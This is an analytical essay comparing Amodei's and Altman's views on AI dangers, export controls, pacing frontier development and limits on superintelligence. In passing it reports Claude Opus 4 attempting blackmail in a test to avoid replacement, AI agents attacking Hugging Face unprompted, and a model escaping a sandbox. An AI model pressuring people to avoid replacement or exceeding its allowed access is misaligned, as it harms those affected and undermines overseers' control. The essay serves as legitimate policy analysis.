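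Amodei also objects to a stable balance of power, because several powers could each have their own AI and leave one another alone, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while repressing their own populations, who would have no AI to defend themselves. He therefore wants democracies to achieve "predominance" and use it to contain autocracies, although his argument about defence requires only that democracies keep up.

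Amodei says much less about the risk that two rivals might end up in a war neither wanted. The clearest exception is half of a footnote, where he notes that governments might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, which could destabilise nuclear conflict. If he ranked war highly as a danger in its own right, he would surely have said more about this.

### The coalition of democracies

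Amodei first set out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. If anything, better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then share the benefits with countries that supported them. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

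In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. Amodei wrote that this made export controls, government limits on selling chips and chip-making equipment abroad, "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. Anthropic made a similar case in a later paper comparing two scenarios for 2028. It said that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

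The June 2026 essay sets out a more detailed plan for the entente. Amodei wants members of a coalition to share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyber defences and shared intelligence. They would also coordinate their safety rules and share medical and economic benefits, to make joining attractive. Democracies would join first, then other countries ready to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world.

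Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. This condition matters because democracies are second on Amodei's list of dangers, and an alliance that only armed them would increase that danger while reducing the first. But he doesn't explain who would expel a powerful member that broke the rules, and it is hard to imagine the coalition expelling the United States.

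The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The comparison is fair for the chips and the mutual defence. But Amodei hopes that rivals will eventually join, and several former Soviet allies did join NATO after the Soviet Union collapsed.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes compulsory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, but not for seizure of power. The government could block a model only because of the four tested risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

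Amodei still worries about seizure of power. A tester can check whether a model helps someone make a virus, but the danger of an obedient drone army depends mostly on who commands it. A broader law would also give more control over AI to the government, which is one of the actors he wants to restrain. Besides the limits on autonomous weapons, he wants laws to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analysing it with AI. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. To restrain companies, he points to bodies like Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, and for foreign autocracies he relies on the coalition.

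### A repressive state need not be an aggressive one

Most of Amodei's reasons for fearing the CCP concern how it treats its own people. But many governments that were brutal to their own people have been cautious abroad, and democracies have started wars. If the Chinese people are the most likely victims, as he says, it isn't obvious why a Chinese lead in AI would threaten anyone else.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, makes a version of this complaint in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks that Amodei starts from China being authoritarian and possibly leading in AI, and concludes too quickly that it could dominate democracies by force. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

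The best reply is that a government may have been cautious in the past more because of war's likely losses than because of its own character. If AI made conquest easy, a state that had never planned to attack anyone might consider it, and its neighbours would have no defence except its goodwill. This argument doesn't depend on China being aggressive today. It would apply to any country with an overwhelming lead, including the United States, although a free press and elections would make it harder for a democratic government to start and sustain a war of conquest.

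Amodei could also reply that repression spreads without an invasion. He says the CCP exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states, where AI-enabled repression may also be the default outcome. And he thinks AI-enabled autocracy is worth preventing even if no country takes over the world. These are good reasons to care about what happens in China and the states that buy from it, but they don't show that China is a military threat to democracies. It is also unclear how much an American lead would help people inside China, where the government already has AI surveillance.

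The argument depends on whether a lead in AI would make conquest easy. Bauschard points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Amodei imagines a country assigning 10 million of its virtual geniuses to drone manufacture and another 10 million to weapons research. They might greatly speed up production, but they would not replace the mines and factories. But China is the world's largest manufacturer, so if factories matter as much as Bauschard thinks, it might need only a small lead in AI to become very dangerous.

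### Could the race itself cause a war?

Bauschard also worries that the race could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Even a state that would prefer peace has a reason to fight now if it expects to be helpless in three years.

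Amodei's doubts about deterrence make this objection stronger. If powerful AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines, an American lead would threaten China's deterrent just as a Chinese lead would threaten America's. Amodei advises democracies to protect their nuclear forces against AI, but he doesn't discuss what Beijing would do if it feared for its own. Some of his language could add to that fear. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers the view that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government.

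In Amodei's defence, giving up the lead wouldn't remove the danger. If China pulled ahead, American leaders would have the same reason to strike before it was too late. Parity might be safer, but on Amodei's account it would be unstable, because a small advantage could grow rapidly. He also offers rivals a way into the coalition, but the CCP would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power, which makes the offer less reassuring to Beijing.

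It would be better for the two sides to talk while they compete, so that each knows roughly what the other is doing. In January Amodei had little hope of this. He described himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, though he thought biological weapons were one narrow area where it might work. He also wanted an international taboo against the worst abuses of AI, although he admitted that politics had turned against such norms. By September he was proposing much more cooperation.

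### Slowing down without losing the lead

In January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down. The most he thought possible was a "slight moderation", in which export controls held China back for a few years and gave democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

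Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This process is called recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research with little human work. The second reason is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

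His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

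Amodei reconciles this with his fear of China by arguing, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. If the lead were, say, nine months, American companies could spend up to nine extra months on safety, but any more would let China pull ahead. He thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous because the Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

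Export controls are meant to make room for a longer slowdown. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Amodei as saying he believes his measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next 3 to 5 years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator the newspaper interviewed, calls the argument contradictory because Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

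Seeking talks with China while keeping technology from it involves a tension but no contradiction. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each tried to keep technology from the other, and Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reports that Amodei made the nuclear comparison when he urged similar talks. It is less clear what China would gain from a deal that left it permanently behind. China shares an interest in not losing control of AI, which might be enough for an agreement on reporting accidents but probably not for one that froze the American lead.

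American critics attacked the plan both as too hostile to China and as too helpful to it. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China" and accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Leavy (2026) makes the opposite charge in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, written for the British site UnHerd.

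Whether slowing down would help China depends on what the American lead consists of. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead in months matters less than its advantage in computing power, which is about nine to one. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and use more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its military. If this is right, American companies could give up some of their lead in models without the United States falling behind. But the advantage would shrink if export controls failed, so Parrack's argument gives Amodei another reason to insist on them.

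### What he would give up for safety

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how quickly AI could take over the work of improving AI, and slow the most advanced development more generally. He still rejects a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting incidents.

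Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with him that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to slow China down.

Anthropic's commitments are small compared with the problem Amodei describes. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the 14 days so inadequate that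 he is nearly speechless. Amodei calls it a "first small step" and an experiment, and a company that waits alone loses ground to its American rivals as well as to China. Even so, a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of how much of the lead over China he would be willing to give up.

These essays suggest that loss of control has become more urgent for Amodei. Both of his reasons for slowing down concern AI that its developers can't understand or control. In September, he listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks of AI, but not seizure of power. The list alone would be weak evidence, but it fits with his new willingness to slow down after years of resisting the idea.

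He hasn't withdrawn the January ranking, however, and his fear of authoritarian power still limits what he will do about loss of control. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, sets different priorities in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the lead throughout and negotiate from it.

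## Altman's essays and posts on who controls AI

Amodei compares dangers at length and sometimes says outright which is worse. Altman's essays and posts are much shorter, and he seldom compares dangers in them, so readers have to infer most of his rankings. He writes most often about who will control AI. Who he fears will control it has changed over the years, and so have his remedies.

### Misaligned AI and autocratic states

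In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman wrote that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He listed misuse first but said little about it. Near the end he was more specific, writing that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too. He didn't say which was worse.

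Altman's proposals mostly addressed accidents and disruption. OpenAI would release its systems gradually so that society could adapt. Later, outsiders might review plans to train new models, and the leading developers might agree to limit how quickly their use of computing power grew.

Three months later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They said it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They suggested instead that developers could agree on a maximum rate of progress, with an international agency backing the agreement. They also wanted the public to set the limits and goals of these systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to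 control a superintelligence*.

Altman's next major statement was about which states would control the future of AI. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, he wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to cement and expand their power. He said there was no third option. He expected authoritarian governments to spy on their citizens in new ways and to build better cyberweapons. He said little there about loss of control.

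Altman recommended a coalition led by the United States. He wanted tighter security at AI companies, many more datacentres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. This is close to the "entente strategy" that Amodei published three months later, so in 2024 the two men broadly agreed about whose power to fear and how to respond.

### Individuals as the remedy

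Altman still feared authoritarian governments in February 2025, when he published *Three Observations*. He saw two likely paths, in which either individuals gained more power or authoritarian governments used AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. But his remedy had shifted from alliances towards giving individuals more freedom to use AI. Unlike an alliance, which protects one country from another, wide access is supposed to protect people from whoever is in charge, including their own government.

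In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

This sequence of tasks implies that distributing a misaligned superintelligence would be a mistake, but it doesn't show that Altman thought loss of control was the worse danger. He also writes about both problems in a fairly relaxed tone. His example of misalignment is social media feeds, which keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, and the reason he gives for spreading access is economic. He doesn't mention biological weapons or war. He expects some things to "go really wrong" and society to learn and adapt quickly.

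### A handful of companies

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, again describes two possible futures, but with companies in the role that authoritarian states had in 2024. In one, a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence and hold the power that comes with it. In the other, people hold that power in a decentralised way. The first of Altman's five principles commits OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power, partly by having democratic processes rather than laboratories settle the main decisions about AI.

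Two months later Altman added other actors. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they didn't want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They argue that societies are more resilient and free when power is widely shared than when it is concentrated. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also want an international organisation that could help the world slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, because they think companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete.

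In August, Altman suggested that the fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power. He told the podcaster David Senra that some people were so nervous about the risks that they felt they had to protect the world and would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*, calls this "almost certainly" a veiled reference to Amodei. Wheatley's inference is reasonable, since few people in the industry have argued for regulation as prominently as Amodei.

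The mechanism Altman describes is plausible. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the obvious precaution is to let only trusted people use it, which means a company or a government has to choose them. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way, it gave defenders a head start, but it also gave a few chosen organisations an ability nobody else had.

But access to AI is different from control over it. Someone with a ChatGPT account can't decide what the model will refuse to do, what it costs or whether it will still be available next year. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, as Wheatley points out, although in 2025 it released two weaker ones that anyone can download and run. Even if everybody had the same model, an organisation that could run millions of copies would be far more powerful than a person who could run one.

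Altman partly answers this. In April he wrote of putting "a lot of compute power into the hands of everyone", which would narrow the gap in how many AI copies people can run. He also wants decisions about AI to be made democratically, but he doesn't say which institutions would make them or whether OpenAI would obey a decision it thought was wrong.

### Two ways it could go very badly

On 14 September 2026, days after Amodei called for companies to slow down, Altman published his clearest ranking in a post on X. He wrote that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). One is that humans lose control of the future to AI, and the other is that AI gives a few people extraordinary power. He described a person or company using a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else".

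The headline on Scribner's article slightly overstates Altman's position, because he didn't say what scared him most. But he did say there were two ways for things to go very badly, loss of control and concentrated power, which puts them above the dangers he left out, such as mass-casualty terrorism and war. He called loss of control "unacceptable" and said the results of concentrated power could be "extremely dystopian", but those descriptions don't clearly put one above the other.

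Altman said that avoiding both dangers would mean "walking a narrow middle path". The path is narrow because reducing one danger can increase the other. A government that feared losing control of AI might put all advanced development in one closely guarded laboratory, which would give whoever ran it enormous power. If the government feared concentrated power more, it might encourage dozens of laboratories, any of which could lose control of a system.

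Altman's proposals in September dealt mainly with loss of control. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* gives the fullest account of them. OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. Altman also welcomed independent auditors and shared standards for monitoring models. He said pacing would mean slower progress than was otherwise possible, though "we do not mean 'stopping'".

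He said that companies had written their older safety rules mostly for the release of finished models, and now had to shift their focus to how they develop models. This fits the dangers he chose to stress. Checks before release are a sensible defence against misuse, because a terrorist generally can't use a model until a company releases it or someone steals it. But they could come too late to stop a model from escaping its developers' control during training.

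Altman also welcomed a federal safety framework, three weeks after warning against trading liberty for safety. The two positions are compatible if the rules restrict how companies train models and leave the public free to use them. He said companies needn't wait for a law, or for an exemption from the competition rules that can stop agreements between rivals, but Amodei wants government help with such agreements.

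Altman wrote in the September post that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That covers a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it leaves open how much risk he would accept to stay ahead of China, which is the concern that limits how far Amodei will slow down.

### Limits on superintelligence

Over the autumn, Altman spoke more about keeping AI itself from gaining too much power. He argued against a single superintelligence in a podcast interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, according to Parekh. In early November he warned against handing decisions over to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

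Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay on pacing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They look at AI through three overlapping "lenses": commercial, national and human. Commercially, they write, competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Nationally, countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security. Both are reasons to keep building. The case for limits comes from the human lens, since neither a successful company nor a secure country guarantees that people in general will keep control of their future.

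The proposal's two principles are that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Suppose a government asks such a system how to run the economy and the advice keeps working. Officials may eventually follow advice they can't check, because ignoring it has always turned out worse. They would no longer really be making the decisions, even though the AI had never disobeyed them. Better alignment wouldn't solve this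 problem, so Altman and Brockman want to limit capability too.

To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at point *i*. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and would use it alongside other tests.

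Perplexity is convenient because a company can calculate it during training, before anyone uses the model. But Pachocki, who suggested it a week earlier, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning at length before they answer, Faisal reports. It also has no obvious human scale, which matters because the proposal is about limits relative to people. A fall from 4 to 3.5 shows that a model has improved, but not how far it exceeds people.

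### Limits without numbers

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Faisal adds that they don't mention government at all, although Amodei had published principles for a law the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary named after the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

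OpenAI's reasons partly explain why the proposal doesn't give a number for its limits. The company presents it as a starting point for shared standards. Altman and Brockman write that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and because they object to companies holding too much power, they could hardly justify choosing the number themselves. They do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. They want the limits to change because a level that is unsafe today might be safe once people can monitor models better.

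These are good reasons not to fix a final limit, but they aren't reasons to avoid suggesting a provisional first one or naming someone to check the safeguards. Whether Downes is right depends largely on who checks them. A limit that can rise still constrains a company if it must satisfy an independent body before moving on, but a company that judges its own safeguards can raise the limit whenever it wants.

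The new post's omission of any role for government is less significant, because Altman has supported one elsewhere. In June he and Pachocki wanted an international organisation, and in September he welcomed a federal framework and asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. But the new post is vaguer about enforcement than the 2023 post in which he and Brockman proposed a limit on the rate of progress and an agency to enforce it.

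Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI companies should worry about the speed of AI as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman argue that a company that slows down alone falls behind, so all the leading companies need the same rules. In September, however, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models on its own, after one escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It shows that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but is weaker evidence of whether it would stop at a limit agreed in advance.

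They also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. In 2023 they thought that stopping its creation worldwide might be impossible. These statements can both be true, but the second weakens the promise in the first, because OpenAI could keep its promise and humanity might still lose control if a rival went ahead.

### Biological weapons and war

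Altman discusses mass-casualty misuse in *Our principles*, under the fourth of its five principles, "Resilience". He writes that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society should prepare "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", meaning defences, such as cleaner indoor air, that work against any germ. He also wants companies to use AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit their flaws.

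In this essay Altman treats biological weapons as a serious but manageable danger. He gives no estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill, and he doesn't claim the defences would be ready in time. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and Pachocki refer to "catastrophic risk" in general and don't mention biological weapons.

Altman and Pachocki compare resilience to the seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars safe enough for everyone to use. But car crashes are frequent and each kills few people, so societies could learn from them over decades. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Amodei's argument about small chances adding up also applies, because giving capable AI to everyone increases the number of people who could attempt an attack.

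Altman and Pachocki would presumably reply that wide access also increases the number of defenders. They write that when power is widely shared, more of the world can help to build resilience. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for disease, for the reasons Amodei gives when he compares the two.

Altman concedes in *Our principles* that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which means he might restrict access if the danger were great enough. In August he criticised others for wanting to trade liberty for safety, so his disagreement with them seems to be about when to make the trade and how large it should be.

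Altman writes even less about war. He doesn't mention it in *The Gentle Singularity*, *Our principles* or *Built for broad benefit*. He comes closest in his 2024 article, where he says authoritarian states would use AI to make cyberweapons. In the November post, he and Brockman list stronger national security among AI's benefits.

Altman's essays don't build his public case around biological weapons or war, whereas Amodei discusses each at length. This doesn't mean that neither danger worries Altman. The essays are mostly about OpenAI's purpose, and an author explaining why everyone should have a product has little reason to dwell on people who might kill with it. In July 2025 he described three categories of danger to a Federal Reserve conference, including an adversary misusing superintelligence.

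### Two kinds of power to fear

Altman and Amodei both fear that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else. Amodei's typical example is a state that seizes power by using drones and surveillance to crush opposition, while Altman's in 2026 is a company, or the person who runs it, whose AI shapes what everyone else thinks and does. That could happen through ordinary commercial success, without anyone using force or breaking the law.

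Amodei and Altman also differ about who is most dangerous. Amodei ranks the CCP first and AI companies last. Altman gives no ranking, but he mentions companies first in both his April and June essays and doesn't name China in either. China's absence is more striking than the order, because his 2024 article was entirely about rivalry with authoritarian states.

Altman and Amodei each propose remedies that suit the dangers they describe. If the worry is that one company's AI will impose a single worldview, it helps to have many competing AIs and users who can choose among them. That would do little against a drone army, which is the kind of threat Amodei's export controls and alliance of governments are meant to address. But such an alliance would do little to stop an American company from gaining too much influence over its own customers.

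Altman's and Amodei's positions partly overlap. Amodei wants anyone facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's, which is a form of the wide access Altman supports. Altman also proposed a coalition in 2024 that was similar to Amodei's alliance, and he has never publicly withdrawn the proposal.

The shared limits that Altman and Brockman now propose might spread power in another way, by letting other companies catch up while the leaders wait at a threshold. But more companies would then have the most dangerous models that the limits allowed. The limits would also need to cover China, or they would hold back only the companies that agreed to them. Amodei's answer to that problem is to preserve the American lead. In the essays he has published since 2024, Altman has proposed only international coordination.

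## What the leaders told legislators, regulators and summits

Altman and Amodei both testified to the US Senate in 2023, before publishing most of the essays discussed so far, and have spoken to officials many times since. Comparing those statements with the essays shows whether the two men name the same dangers when speaking to people who could regulate their companies.

### Two Senate hearings in 2023

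Altman testified first, on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023).

Altman was slower to say what he feared. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that jobs probably weren't Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

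He was more definite about persuasion. With an election due the next year, he called AI's ability to manipulate people one of his greatest concerns. He asked for safety standards, independent audits and an agency to license the most capable models. He suggested that the standards might include testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and that licensing might begin with models that could change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. But he didn't explain how loss of control or biological weapons might lead to a catastrophe.

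Amodei was much more specific when he addressed the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the dangers by when he expected them. Privacy, bias and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Later, at a date he did not specify, people might struggle to control autonomous systems, which in the extreme case could threaten all of humanity.

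Amodei asked the senators to focus on the next two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that aren't in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He projected a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all the missing steps within that period.

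That period ended in July 2026. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to what he forecast. But he had also warned that many more people would become able to carry out an attack, and the 2025 laboratory trial of novices gives little support to that warning.

Amodei said that biological, cyber and radiological misuse should have "top priority in testing" because these threats were severe and imminent. His ranking reflected what Congress could usefully do at the time, and he didn't say these threats were worse than loss of control. He thought loss of control was too abstract and distant for legislators to tackle directly, but that they could prepare for it by dealing with nearer dangers.

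He asked that the United States secure the whole supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers. He also asked that new models be required to pass safety tests during training and before release, and that the government fund research on testing, preferably through NIST, the federal standards agency. He warned that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", but said this might be necessary. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, partly returning to what he had told Congress three years earlier.

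Altman and Amodei both wanted the government to check powerful models before release. The clearest difference was that Amodei also wanted to protect America's lead in AI, partly to give the country "breathing room" to regulate its own companies. He said little else about rivalry between countries, except that AI could change the balance of power.

### Amodei after the Paris summit

By February 2025, Amodei was giving that rivalry much more attention. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called the AI Action Summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects for the next summit.

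He began with the need for democracies to lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries couldn't use it to "establish global military dominance". He then raised security risks, including terrorists with biological or nuclear weapons and AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Last, he discussed economic change, which he thought could be the largest ever in the world's labour market. He expected AI to resemble a "country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

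The order is weak evidence of a ranking, since he wanted all three at the top of the agenda, and DeepSeek's success a few weeks before the summit might explain why he started with the democracies' lead. But it does match the order he gave explicitly in January 2026, when he rated the seizure of power above terrorism.

### Altman in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to Fortune (2025), it was his first appearance in Congress for two years, and he stressed that ill-considered regulation shouldn't slow America down.

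The written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) contains only a few lines on danger. Altman wrote that AGI had to be safe, that its abilities would "create new risk areas", and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. He didn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The bad outcome he described was authoritarian AI prevailing over an American-led version. He expected AGI before the end of President Trump's term, and his main request was for more infrastructure (chips, energy and supercomputers).

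He didn't mention any further dangers in his spoken opening. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143* records that he put his prepared text aside and talked about growing up with a computer in St. Louis and the spirit of American innovation.

Later, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed NIST to help develop standards. "I don't think we need it," Altman replied, but added that it could be helpful. The witnesses from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Two years earlier, Altman had wanted a federal agency with the power to take away a company's licence. In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman.

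By this hearing, Altman said almost nothing to the Senate about catastrophe and talked about competition with China instead. The subject of the hearing partly explains this, but witnesses write their own statements. Seven weeks later, a witness from Anthropic handled a very similar subject differently.

### Clark before the China committee

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In the *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he agreed that America should win the race but called winning "necessary but not sufficient". He described AI as a "proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", because people could misuse it and it could do things its creators never intended.

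For misuse, Clark relied mainly on Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's R1. The updated version of R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about turning biology into weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Even the Claude models didn't refuse about half of the questions. R1 was also less capable on tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, scoring about 22 out of 100 whereas Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. In written answers that September, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark said that the R1 models didn't create materially new national security risks.

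Clark's example of an accident came from Anthropic's own model. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly, and that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The first claim doesn't support the second, because if every major developer's models do this, American companies hadn't solved the problem either. He could more safely have said that Congress can make American companies test for this behavior but can't make Chinese companies do so.

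Clark recommended stronger export controls first, then more federal testing and faster use of AI by government, especially by the intelligence agencies. He still discussed catastrophe, but largely as another reason to stay ahead of China. In December 2025 his colleague Tarun Chhabra went further, telling a Senate committee that the one point to remember was that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

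Representative Seth Moulton asked Clark which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark wrote that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions and that developers should be open about what their models can do. To promote such norms, he recommended export controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies and a law making permanent the federal centre that tests AI models. He didn't name any military use of AI that all countries should give up.

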